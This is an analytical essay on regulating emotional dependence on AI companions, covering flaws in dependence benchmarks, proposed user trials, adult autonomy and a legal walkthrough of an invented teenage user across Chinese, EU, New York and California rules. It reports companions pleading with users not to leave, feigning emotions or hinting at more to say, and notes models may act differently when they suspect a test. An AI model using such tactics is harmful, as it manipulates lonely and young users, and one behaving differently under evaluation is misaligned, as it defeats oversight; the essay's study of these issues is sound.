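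The outside experts considered the example conversations an adequate test of the criterion in only 20 of 33 assessments. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models under test, and it and GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same family, had the two highest overall scores. This doesn't prove that its scoring was biased towards its own family, but adding a second judge from another company would have been an easy precaution.

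### OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI publishes a score for what it calls emotional reliance. The score is the share of a model's replies that don't break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment to ChatGPT, and it appears in system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

| Date of card | Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Difficult conversations | GPT-5, August version: 0.507 | GPT-5, October version: 0.976 |
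| November 2025 | Difficult conversations | GPT-5, October version: 0.986 | GPT-5.1 Instant: 0.945 |
| August 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version: 0.989 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.961 |
| August 2026 | Users under 18 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version: 0.937 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.921 |

The large improvement in the first row, from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), is partly due to the company's choice of test cases that its existing models were handling badly. A new model can appear much better on cases chosen this way, even if it would do no better on a fresh set.

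The scores are not comparable between cards either. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published sixteen days later, the August version of GPT-5 scores 0.688 instead of 0.507. A regulator who set a pass mark of 0.6 would have failed the same version in October and passed it in November.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a harder kind of test, in which a simulated user responds to the model over a long conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the policy in 3.9% of its replies, compared with 1.1% for the model it replaced. Even that more than threefold rise was not statistically significant, so the test may be too small to detect changes that matter. The scoring also makes failures look rare. If each reply had an independent 3.9% chance of failing, 55% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one failure, against about 20% for the older model.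 (In reality failures probably cluster in particular conversations, which would make both figures lower.)

OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol on real users, and it said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The difference could have an innocent explanation; for example, simulated users may be much more persistent than real ones. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the company's next flagship model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18.

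A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It has much less reason to suspect a test when it has talked to someone every night for a year. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried to make their simulated users convincing but could not tell how often the models recognised them as simulated. This could skew the results in either direction, since a model might behave unusually well because it is being evaluated, or go along with a scenario because it takes it to be artificial.

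### Does a bad score predict dependent users?

None of these tests comes with evidence that passing it means less dependence among users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that they measure proxies, and that a chatbot that passes may not leave its users any less dependent. INTIMA and OpenAI's emotional reliance scores also rate a chatbot's replies rather than its effect on users. A six-turn conversation can't reproduce the slow build-up of dependence over months that worries Roeingh.

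Existing data give some reason to expect that test results would predict dependence poorly. In the month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmest version of the model was the most sycophantic, but people grew most attached to a moderately warm one. A sycophancy test would have picked the wrong version as the most likely to create attachment. Tests aimed at dependence might do better, but the relationship between test scores and dependence may not be linear.

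Real conversations don't answer the question either. In the chats that companion users donated to Nguyen and colleagues, signs of emotional dependence appeared alongside signs of relational harm 25 times. One participant told the chatbot how sad it was to be confiding in software because they had nobody else. The transcript can't show whether the chatbot contributed to this person's isolation, however carefully someone grades its replies.

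To validate a test, researchers would need to give similar groups of people several versions of a companion that score differently on it. Comparing existing products wouldn't isolate the product's effect, because someone who installs a romantic companion app is probably lonelier to begin with than someone who opens ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet. If the versions with worse scores made more people dependent, regulators could in future use the test instead of the slow trial.

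### What only a provider can do

Technology companies routinely run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. OpenAI ran them for GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI, early results suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant gave more undesirable replies about emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5, though with low statistical confidence, and that GPT-5.1 Thinking gave fewer than its predecessor, with high confidence. These comparisons counted undesirable replies but did not measure whether the users who received them became dependent.

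Retention, the usual commercial measure, is the share of users who keep coming back. It can't show on its own whether a product creates dependence, because people return both to things they like and to things they can't give up. A version that raises retention without changing dependence may simply be better. If both rise, the company has a problem that it would miss by measuring only retention.

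In a useful trial, a companion app company might invite adults who have just signed up, tell them about the study, and randomly give half of them the normal version and half a version that never sends messages such as "I miss you". The trial would use new customers because existing ones may grieve if their companion suddenly changes. It would run for six months, with a follow-up after a year, since a month is probably too short for dependence to develop.

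The main outcome would be the proportion of people who report all three parts of dependence: emotional need, failed attempts to cut down, and harm to sleep, work or relationships. Interviewers who don't know which version someone had would check a sample of the answers. The analysis would include everyone, even people who deleted the app. Otherwise, a version that drove healthy users away would seem to increase dependence among the rest. The company would also record retention and minutes of use.

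The trial would have to be large. Suppose 2% of users become dependent with one version and 3% with the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need final answers from about 3,800 people in each group. If three in five dropped out, as in the four-week ChatGPT trial, it would have to enrol about 9,500 per group. If the rate instead rose by half from 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for heightened attachment, it would need final answers from about 52,000 per group. A university would struggle to recruit that many people, but a large provider could do it in days.

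This design shows which version creates more dependence, but not whether the companion creates any. To find that out, the company would need a third group that had to wait six months for the app, and lonely people on a waiting list would probably download a competitor's app instead.

Companies also have a reason to avoid such trials, because plaintiffs could use a finding that a best-selling feature makes people dependent as evidence in a lawsuit. A company that measures only retention can truthfully say it didn't know about the dependence. A regulator could weaken this incentive by requiring every large provider to run the trials.

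### Trials on minors

With minors, a provider could switch off a suspect feature for a random half of the teenagers who already have it, rather than introduce the feature to new users. Nobody would receive anything riskier than before, and the trial would still be informative. Parents would have to consent, and the teenagers would have to agree. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial, and the company would need to respond to signs of suicide risk in both groups.

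Leaving the feature on for the other half is unacceptable if there is already strong evidence that it does harm. If nobody knows whether it does, this seems better than the usual alternative, which is to leave it on for everyone and learn nothing. The company can also limit any harm by switching the feature off for everyone as soon as a clear difference appears between the two groups.

The law will soon restrict such trials. From January 2027, New York will ban twelve features for minors, so a company there couldn't lawfully keep a comparison group of minors who still had them. A provider can partly avoid this problem by introducing required changes before the deadline, starting with randomly chosen teenagers. A gap of several weeks between the groups would be too short to study dependence properly, but long enough to detect changes in sleep or in how hard teenagers find it to log off.

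### What outsiders can obtain

Independent researchers can already test many models without a company's permission. They can send messages through the interfaces that companies sell to software developers, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did, and publish the transcripts for others to check. But those interfaces may lack the finished product's memory, instructions and safeguards, which shape much of a companion's personality.

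Testers can instead open ordinary accounts. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teenage mode in August 2026, which OpenAI promised would behave less like a "friend". Explicit sexual roleplay stayed blocked, but some other protections got worse. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's account, and the parent's account received no alert. They rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for all under-18s, a verdict that covers far more than dependence. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported improvements in all six of its own tests for teenagers. Those tests measured how the model replied, whereas parental alerts are part of the wider product.

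Researchers can also ask users to donate conversations or join a trial, though people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. But they need the company's help to get the data that would answer the main question: which version each user had, how their use changed over months, and how they were doing at the end. System cards aren't a substitute for this data, since OpenAI's cards give scores for emotional reliance but not the conversations behind them, so nobody outside the company can check whether the grader was right.

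Public authorities can demand more, as the FTC did when it ordered seven companies to hand over usage figures and any research on harm. California will require independent audits, though the public will see only summaries. An auditor with access to transcripts could confirm that a companion doesn't beg users to stay. To find out whether the companion makes users dependent, the auditor would also need the power to order a trial, or at least to see the results of any trials the company has already run.

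## Should the law target dependence itself, and should it protect adults from it?

The law has good reason to restrict what companies do to make people dependent on an AI companion, but much less reason to intervene when an adult is dependent and content. The disagreement over a separate legal category is partly about the evidence and partly about how far a government may protect adults from their own choices.

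### The case for a separate category

The argument for a category of its own has four premises:

1. A companion can harm someone gradually, through messages that are harmless one by one.
2. Rules against deception, harmful content and manipulation don't prevent this.
3. Providers profit when users become dependent.
4. Users can't easily see it coming, so they can't protect themselves.

Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* that isolated remarks rarely cause the harm. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* wanted to go to a concert, but her parents did not support it. Her AI companion told her that they might not understand how precious that kind of fulfilment was to her. A good friend might say the same, but a companion that responded like this to every family argument for a year could turn her against her parents without ever sending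 a message that a moderator would remove.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* reports some experimental evidence of gradual change from the four-week ChatGPT trial. Among people randomly assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among those randomly assigned impersonal topics, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift. But a changed preference is not in itself a harm, and people assigned personal topics scored lower for dependence than those who chose their own. Fraser and colleagues accept that the deaths linked to chatbots don't establish a general causal link. Gradual harm to ordinary adults is plausible but far from proven.

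Existing rules leave a gap, since people can become dependent on a companion that breaks none of them. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, add that laws usually list vulnerable groups in advance, whereas a companion's user may become vulnerable through the relationship itself. A critic can reply that it's unclear what a company has done wrong if it has neither deceived nor pressured anyone. The cases that existing rules miss are also the ones in which it is hardest to blame the provider.

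Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, points out that people stay on a social network because their friends are there. A chatbot lacks this advantage, so it has to keep users through their attachment to it. Goutbeek worries most about advertising, which OpenAI announced for ChatGPT's free tier in January 2026, because it rewards companies for long, intimate conversations. On this view, subscriptions are safer because every message costs the company money, which makes subscribers who write few messages the most profitable.

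Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) argue in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* that companion apps sell continued access to a relationship, and so make money from the user's reliance. That seems right, since a subscriber who would grieve for her companion is unlikely to cancel. But the incentive doesn't always favour dependence. In the goodbye experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people were more inclined to quit when the companion begged them to stay, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o even though many users were attached to it. A weaker claim still holds, that companies often gain from dependence and rarely bear any harm it causes. Fraser and colleagues compare this to pollution, which works only if the gradual harm is real.

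*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* suggests that users may not see dependence coming, and compares the process to a friendship forming at work. Someone asks an AI for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague involved, gets a sympathetic answer and comes back the next time she is upset, without ever having decided to look for emotional support from software.

Yet some users recognise their own dependence. Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 adults in November 2025, and one said of being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, "I am not blind. I see that I am," but kept using it. (All 20 came from online communities for companion users, so the sample leaves out people who had quit.) Users may fail to foresee dependence and recognise it only once leaving has become painful, in which case warnings are a weak remedy. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* recommends one warning at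 sign-up, which would at least come before any attachment forms, and another when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support.

### Is it wrong to need a companion?

Fraser and colleagues concede that psychologists don't usually speak of dependency when someone needs a spouse or a close friend. Eom and colleagues see reliance as part of what makes any intimate relationship matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that supportive relationships can strengthen people's autonomy by building their confidence, though it finds the effect of AI companions more ambiguous. If needing someone is normal, a law that targets dependence on chatbots may reflect little more than distaste for them.

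One reply is that an AI companion isn't a friend in the full sense. In *Captive friends* (2025), the philosopher Dan Weijers starts from the idea that friends should be free to end the friendship. Most AI companions can't do this, so their users never have to behave well to keep them.

However, the company behind a companion can stop offering it or change it overnight. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, treats this one-sided power as a central and neglected problem. A wife whose husband turns cold can ask him why and perhaps forgive him, but when a company makes a companion colder, the user can confront only the character, which didn't make the decision. Ordinary human relationships lack this kind of one-sided power, but it is a better argument for rules on how companies treat attached users than for rules against attachment.

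### Vagueness, and the alternative of consumer law

Ambrose, writing for the think tank ITIF, objects to "nebulous" definitions of harm and to blaming sycophancy, and prefers narrow safeguards against documented harms. Nguyen and colleagues offer researchers a working definition of overreliance. For the law, Fraser and colleagues point out that courts already apply open standards such as reasonableness, so a legislature could impose a general duty of care requiring providers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests.

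Courts can apply such a duty to drivers because they have a long history of cases and most people roughly agree on what a careful driver does. There is no such agreement yet on how a careful AI companion should respond when a lonely man tells it that it is all he has. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that the United Kingdom once planned a broad duty of care for online platforms and, under pressure for clarity, turned it into fairly specific rules. The same could easily happen to a duty of care for AI companions.

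Critics of a new category can also point to existing laws, such as the consumer protection rules that the FTC's chairman plans to use and the product liability law under which families are suing. Weiner (2026), in *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, wants general privacy law and large civil penalties for injuring children as the immediate remedy.

Goutbeek thinks that the EU's existing laws have the right principles but are too hard to enforce, and in April 2026 proposed three additions to consumer law, none of them limited to minors:

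- a restriction on advertising in AI products that people use for emotional support or therapy;
- a duty of care that depends on how people actually use a product, whatever its marketing says;
- an independent body to rate companions, modelled on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested cars since 1997.

A rating body is attractive because it can influence manufacturers without the power to punish them. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars, has no such power, yet when it gave the Rover 100 one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making the car. But crash tests predict injuries. In one comparison, the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. Chatbot tests have not been shown to predict harm in this way, so for now a rating could steer a worried buyer to the wrong product.

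Consumer law suits adults well in one respect, because it judges the company's conduct rather than the user's condition. It doesn't cover dependence that arises without an unfair practice. Supporters of a separate category would call that a serious omission, but the law may be right to go no further for adults.

### Privacy, and the people who could lose support

To identify dependent users, a company has to read their most private conversations or have software read them. Some people who use companions worry about much smaller intrusions. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues supported age limits but opposed OpenAI's plan to verify ages through an outside company, because the plan would attach names and birth dates to accounts.

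Interventions that follow detection can also hurt users. Another interviewee said that ChatGPT's tone changed and a blue badge appeared under its reply. "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling," said the user, who had filed a complaint against OpenAI under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Fraser and colleagues think OpenAI's practice of moving severely distressed users to a less emotional model is promising, because it directs them towards something safer. Both judgements could be right, since an intervention that helps someone in a crisis may humiliate someone who is only sad.

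The privacy objection is nearly decisive against a duty to monitor individual adults who haven't asked for it. It doesn't count against rules on a companion's behaviour, because an inspector can test that behaviour from her own account.

Another worry is that regulation will take support away from people who have little else. The therapist Amy Sutton, in TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*, warns that banning apps that relieve loneliness may just push the problem elsewhere. She says AI fills a vital gap for people whom human relationships have repeatedly failed. Critics of the EU KIDS Act fear that protection based on age alone may further exclude disabled people, migrants and the undocumented, according to Euronews' *The EU wants to protect children online. What about everyone else?* (2026).

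Supporters of regulation can answer that isolated people are also the most at risk. Zhang Qiyang of Singapore Management University, quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), argues that companions could widen social inequality because well-connected people benefit while those who most need human support face the greatest risk. Sutton partly agrees, since she thinks most of today's tools try to bring users back instead of helping them move on.

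China's experience suggests that the worry about lost support is justified. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed or restructured companion features in response to the new Measures, according to *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank. Just Security reports that the leading companies removed custom personas first and left their general-purpose assistants in place. The Measures don't forbid adults to have companions, but when a company can't tell what counts as inducing dependence, the safest way to comply is to withdraw the product. Users who were content with their companions then lose them too.

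### Why most Western laws stop at 18

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may not coerce an adult merely for his own good, but he excluded children from this principle. Western companion laws draw roughly the same line. Legislators also have practical reasons to treat children differently, because the best-known deaths were of teenagers and American courts give states more freedom to regulate speech when they are protecting children. Western protections for adults mostly add information or choice, such as New York's disclosures and the off switch in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act.

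Adults can be vulnerable too, which is an objection to setting the limit by age. As Fraser and colleagues point out, vulnerability depends on circumstances such as isolation, mental health and access to support. But an age limit has a major advantage, because nobody has to assess an adult's state of mind before he can use an app.

China's bans on inducing dependence protect users of every age. FDD thinks they reflect both the country's habits of censorship and a genuine recognition of what companions can do, including shaping people's beliefs. A government worried about that influence has a reason to cover adults that is unrelated to their welfare. The protection could still help lonely adults, but this possible motive is a reason for other countries to be careful about copying it.

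The Measures also single out older people, whom providers must guide towards healthy use. Issues in Science and Technology's *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* offers some support for extra care. It argues that consent means little when someone with dementia can't understand that she is talking to a machine, and cites a study in which 69% of older adults were uncomfortable with being allowed to believe that an artificial companion was human. But these concerns are about deception and the capacity to consent, and old age is a poor guide to either. Chen Xiulan, the 78-year-old retired teacher in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, asks an assistant whether she can eat sweet potatoes for breakfast with diabetes, and doesn't seem to need protection from it.

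### Choosing a companion, and being made to need one

Suppose a woman subscribes to a romantic companion. She enjoys its affection, knowing that it is software and that the company profits if she stays. Teo and colleagues argue that people can exercise their autonomy by seeking connection in this way. Now suppose the companion starts asking her every day whether she still loves it, as one did with a participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. She didn't ask for this, and it works by making her feel responsible for something that nearly everyone assumes can't suffer if she leaves. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that companions avoid expressing vulnerability or fear that triggers people's protective instincts, unless a clear benefit outweighs the harm.

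The law can distinguish between these cases. An adult can agree to affection, but the provider should not add pressure that she never requested. Goutbeek's proposal goes too far here, because it would treat a chatbot as deceptive if it presents itself as in love with the user. A subscriber who has paid for a fictional boyfriend isn't deceived when the chatbot says it loves her.

In practice the line is hard to draw. Teo and colleagues note that a language model's human manner often arises without anyone designing it deliberately. The woman also can't know when she first subscribes how she will feel in a year, and by the time she renews, she is already attached. Pataranutaporn and Mahari complain in *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’* that debates about AI concentrate on subversion and neglect seduction. Seduction is difficult to regulate because it gives people what they want.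 Wanting something more after a year of enjoying it doesn't make the choice invalid, because the same reasoning would invalidate most marriages.

An adult can also choose in advance to restrict himself. Many countries let gamblers bar themselves from betting sites for a fixed period. A similar rule for AI companions would let the man who keeps reinstalling his app lock himself out for six months, with no way to reverse the decision early. The company wouldn't have to diagnose him as dependent, because he would have requested the lockout himself.

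### A contented adult with few other ties

The hardest case is a woman of 55 who lives alone, works from home and talks to her companion for four hours a day. She has no close friends. She joined a choir once and hated it. She says she is happier than she has been for years, and she would be devastated to lose the companion.

Whether she is worse off depends on what the companion replaced. Goutbeek points out that time taken from friends and family is a concern, while time a person would otherwise have spent alone or scrolling through social media may be a gain. She has lost something if she stopped visiting her sister because the companion was easier, but the harm is hard to identify if nobody was visiting her anyway. Asia Times mentions a 2025 study of Chinese companion users in which frequent use went with less loneliness and better well-being but also with more dependence, which did not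 cancel out the benefits. The same may be true of her.

Her happiness doesn't completely settle the question. People sometimes stop wanting what they no longer expect to get, which philosophers call an adaptive preference, and she may be content because she has given up on human company. That possibility gives a friend or doctor good reason to ask her about it, but it's a poor reason to overrule her by law, since a regulator can't distinguish resignation from a real preference for solitude and would have nothing to offer in place of the companion. A notice would tell her what she already knows, and a two-hour limit would leave her alone for more of the day.

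She does need protection from the company, because she has more to lose than almost any other user. Eom and colleagues recommend attention to how providers announce major changes and how users can appeal against safety interventions. Goutbeek would require providers to plan for the end of a service and let users take their data to a competitor, which might also make it easier to shut down an unsafe model. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends that designers preserve a shared history through upgrades. These measures would make it easier for her to remain dependent, which is an uncomfortable result for a law meant to reduce dependence. But they would also respect her choice and limit the company's power to exploit her.

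The answer changes if the companion talks her out of accepting her sister's invitations. A regulator should then act against the provider, whether or not she complains. The answer also changes if she tries to cut down and fails. She should then be able to get a lock on her account and help from a person, if she chooses to ask for them.

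## What would a regulator have to prove under each law?

Under most of these laws, a regulator could win a case without showing that anyone is emotionally dependent. The easiest breaches to prove concern what a companion wrote, what it remembered and how long it kept a child talking. Only one clause of China's Measures would require proof of actual dependence, and only the EU's proposed KIDS Act would require proof that dependence is likely.

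In this invented case, Nora is 15 and lonely. Her AI companion, which plays a close friend, tells her that it missed her, asks about yesterday's quarrel with her mother, and pleads with her to stay when she says goodbye. She now spends three hours a day with it. She gave a false birth year when she signed up, but she often mentions her school year in the chat. Nobody knows whether she has ever tried to cut down, and her marks haven't fallen. It is autumn 2027, when the new laws in New York and California will both apply. The case also assumes, optimistically, that the KIDS Act has passed as proposed.

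### China

Article 8, which bans excessive catering to users, inducing dependence and damaging real relationships, is the most obvious provision but also the hardest to use. An official would have to prove that Nora is dependent, without a definition to apply, and that the companion made her so. If the clause covers only catering that leads to dependence and then to damaged relationships, the official would also have to prove that damage, and one quarrel that the companion didn't start is poor evidence of it.

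A breach of Article 19 is much easier to prove, because the article bars a provider from obstructing a user's exit by keeping the interaction going, and the transcript contains Nora's goodbye, the time she sent it and the pleading that followed. The provider could answer that "goodnight" is a remark to a character, not a request to end the service, and that she could have closed the window. But the Measures treat speech and keywords as ways of leaving, so that defence may well fail.

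The Measures also require time limits for minors but do not specify how many hours. The provider would blame the missing limits on the user's false birth year. That is a weak excuse, because the provider must take effective steps to identify minors and she keeps mentioning school.

Providers hold most of the evidence. According to Latham & Watkins, they must keep network logs as the law requires and let users copy or delete their chat history, so Nora could give officials the conversation herself. Officials can also summon a company's legal representative for an interview when a service poses significant safety risks.

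Chinese administrative law forbids a penalty when the facts are unclear or the evidence is insufficient, and an agency has to justify its decision if the company sues. The agency would probably start with a warning and an order to correct the problem. It would impose a fine only if the company refused or the case was serious. Nothing known about Nora would justify the higher maximum fine for cases that endanger life or health.

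### The proposed EU KIDS Act

The companion's question about the quarrel would be the easiest breach to prove in Europe. Article 14(1)(b) restricts the use of a minor's earlier conversations, so two transcripts from consecutive days would be enough to start a case. The provider might say it kept the quarrel in memory for Nora's safety, but that would be more convincing if she had said she was afraid of her mother.

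An authority could prove a breach of the rule against designs "likely to create emotional dependencies" without examining Nora, but it would need evidence of how the design tends to affect minors. The provider holds the best evidence: its risk assessment, its monitoring after release, and any experiments comparing versions of the companion.

Published research would help a regulator only a little, because the experiments on pleading and on warm chatbots studied adults and didn't measure dependence in the full sense. A provider could fairly say that nobody has shown that its design makes children dependent.

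Whether that answer succeeds depends on who bears the burden of proof. Euractiv reports that technology companies will have to prove their services are safe by design. If authorities apply the law that way, a provider that never tested for dependence will struggle to defend itself. If an authority must instead establish the likelihood itself, the same provider benefits from not having tested. Settling this would probably take a court ruling.

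Nora's false birth year would matter less under the KIDS Act than in some other places, because the provider would have to treat every user as a minor until an age check showed otherwise (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce the KIDS Act's rules, while data protection authorities would remain responsible for personal data. Two regulators could therefore examine the stored record of the same quarrel.

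Until the proposal becomes law, a regulator would have to rely mainly on Article 5 of the AI Act. When the article's ban took effect in February 2025, 5Rights welcomed it in *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal* as a way to remove systems that manipulate developing minds. But the regulator would have to show that a companion had caused significant harm or was likely to, and Nora's three hours a day, with no known effect on her life, probably wouldn't be enough. BEUC also thinks the article is of limited use against companions because it is unclear which practices count as manipulative.

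### New York

One evening's transcript could show four of the twelve features that New York prohibits. "I missed you" suggests that the companion has human emotions and implies a personal relationship. The pleading is an emotional appeal, and the quarrel is a personal matter from an earlier session. The attorney general would not have to show that any of this affected Nora.

Her age is also easier to deal with under the statute than it first appears. The company would say it believed the birth year and didn't actually know she was a minor. But the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) sets a second condition, that the operator must have checked her age by a permitted method, and a birth year typed at sign-up doesn't count. The company would therefore need to produce evidence of a proper check. It generally has to delete the information collected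 for that check, but may keep what it needs to show compliance.

As in most American civil cases, the attorney general would have to show that a violation is more likely than not. The act also allows a suit when a company is only "about to" break the law. It requires the attorney general to run a complaint website, where Nora's mother could submit screenshots.

A provider's best defence based on the bill's wording is that a single unexpected reply is not a "design feature". Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers it uncertain whether one such reply can create liability. The defence is weaker if the companion pleads with users repeatedly. It also conflicts with the bill's purpose, since the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them.

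The other defences are objections to the law itself. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the vague wording raises free-speech concerns. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version imposed strict liability for conduct that deceives nobody. For most of the features in the final act, a regulator still wouldn't have to show deception or intent, which is why a case would be so easy to prove. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued that a 7-year-old and a 16-year-old use the internet differently, and proposed protecting only children under 13, which would have excluded Nora.

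The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation. The total for the four features would be $100,000 if a court counted each feature once, or $3 million if it counted each feature on each of 30 days. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the attorney general could also ask a court to shut down the chatbot.

### California

In California, a regulator could most easily use a usage log to prove that Nora's three hours exceeded SB 1119's default limit of two hours a day. The company would have a defense if Nora's mother had raised the limit. Two transcripts would show that the companion's memory was on when it should have been off.

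Violations involving pleading or claims of emotion are harder to prove. The law lists both behaviours, but it requires a company only to take "reasonable measures" to prevent them. A transcript shows that the measures failed once, but not that they were unreasonable. A prosecutor would want to know what the company tested, how often its companion pleaded in those tests, and what the company did after the first complaint.

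The law creates useful records for such a case. In the final text reproduced by CalMatters, operators must document their risk assessments and give outsiders a way to report incidents. Audited companies must keep the relevant documents while the companion is in use and for five years afterwards. The attorney general can use a confidential audit report as evidence, though the first audits may not be finished until 2029. Parents keep their right under California privacy law to request their child's personal information, which could include conversations with the companion.

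The case could fail over Nora's age. The law relies on age information that a phone's operating system or app store sends to the app. If Nora's mother set up the phone under the mother's own name, the app would receive a signal that the user is an adult. Under California's age-signal law, a company must disregard the signal if it has clear and convincing information that the user's age is different. Nora's remarks about her school year might qualify, but only if the company's systems detected them.

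A prosecutor would also have to prove fault. The penalty for negligence is up to $5,000 per affected child, which is trivial for Nora alone, but a company that had left the limits off for 20,000 children could owe $100 million. If someone at the company had written in an internal message that pleading was good for retention, that message could help prove intent, which triples the maximum.

### The same companion with a 40-year-old

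If the user is 40 instead, the result changes least under China's rules. Articles 8 and 19 protect users of any age, so the companion's pleading is still a possible breach, and the user must still get a reminder after two continuous hours of use. The companion may be a virtual partner and may remember the quarrel.

In New York, California and the EU, the result depends heavily on whether the provider has checked the user's age. If it hasn't, New York still prohibits the features, California requires the children's limits, and the KIDS Act would apply by default. Once the provider has properly established that she is 40, she loses nearly all of this protection. An adult who proves her age is agreeing, perhaps without realising it, to a companion that is allowed to plead with her.

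The remaining duties in New York and California mostly concern disclosure and suicide. New York's 2025 law requires operators to notify users that the companion isn't human and to have a way to detect suicidal thoughts. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises operators to decide how often to give the notice and to assess how they will detect such thoughts. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, whereas California's SB 243 lets injured people sue. Neither statute prohibits a companion from pleading with an adult to stay if it gives every required notice and handles suicidal messages properly.

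In Europe, she could rely on Article 5 of the AI Act, which sets a threshold of significant harm, and on general consumer law. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would help her more, because it would treat continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A regulator would then have to show that the pleading was likely to distort that decision, which is much easier than showing that it made her dependent.

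| Rule | What a regulator must show | Must it prove dependence? | Available evidence | Likely defence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Article 8 (all ages) | The provider induced dependence, and perhaps damaged real relationships | Yes | Transcripts, logs, interviews with the user and her family | She isn't dependent, or the app didn't cause it | 100,000 yuan; 200,000 if it endangers life or health and causes harm |
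| China, Article 19 (all ages) | The service kept her talking after she asked to leave | No | Transcript with times | A goodbye isn't a request to end the service | As above |
| EU KIDS Act, dependence rule (proposed, minors) | The design is likely to create dependence | Only its likelihood | Risk assessment, monitoring, experiments | No study shows that effect | None until adopted |
| EU KIDS Act, memory rule (proposed, minors) | The companion used an earlier conversation | No | Transcripts from two days | Safety required it | None until adopted |
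| EU AI Act, Article 5 (all ages) | Manipulation or exploitation distorted behaviour, with significant harm or its likelihood | No, but it must show the harm | Transcripts, medical or school records | The harm is not significant | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York S9051-B (minors and unchecked users) | The operator offered a listed feature | No | One transcript, age-check records | A stray reply isn't a design feature; free speech | $25,000 per violation |
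| California SB 1119, behaviours (minors and unchecked users) | The operator took no reasonable measures against a listed behaviour | No | Transcripts, test records, complaints | The measures were reasonable | $15,000 per affected child |
| California SB 1119, time and memory (minors and unchecked users) | The default limits were missing | No | Usage log, transcripts | A parent changed them, or the age signal showed an adult | $15,000 per affected child |
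| New York's 2025 law (all ages) | Notices or a suicide protocol were missing | No | Screenshots, test conversations | The notices appeared | $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 (all ages) | A required notice or protocol was missing, and someone suffered injury | No | Screenshots, evidence of the injury | No reasonable person would have been misled | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

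### What each kind of rule asks of an inspector

Under a rule about the user's condition, such as China's duty to notify users who show signs of excessive dependence, a regulator would have to prove something close to a diagnosis. Three hours of chatting a day might be a sign of dependence, but the provider can reply that the user likes talking, and no questionnaire has a tested cut-off that would settle the dispute. To penalize a company for failing to show a notice, an inspector would also have to question the user, who may be a lonely teenager, about her private life.

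A rule about likely effect avoids questioning the user but needs a test that predicts dependence, and nobody has validated one. Legislators can make such a rule easier to apply by adding examples, which give inspectors a place to start. Article 9 of the KIDS Act bans social media designs that are likely to encourage compulsive use, and Galissaire notes that it names several, including autoplay and endless feeds. A similar list for companions could include pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye, and there is experimental evidence that this affects behaviour.

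An inspector can check a list of forbidden behaviours by opening an account in the name of a 15-year-old and reading the replies. But the same words can be manipulative in one conversation and kind in another. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." A school counsellor might say the same to a child who has just disclosed that someone is hurting her, but in New York the sentence might count as prohibited flattery. An attorney general is unlikely to sue over that sentence alone, but a cautious company could filter it out anyway, making its chatbot colder to the children who most need encouragement.

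A list of tactics can also miss effective ones. In the goodbye experiments, hinting that the companion had one more thing to say kept people longer than begging did. Such a hint isn't obviously an emotional appeal, so it might be allowed under New York's test.

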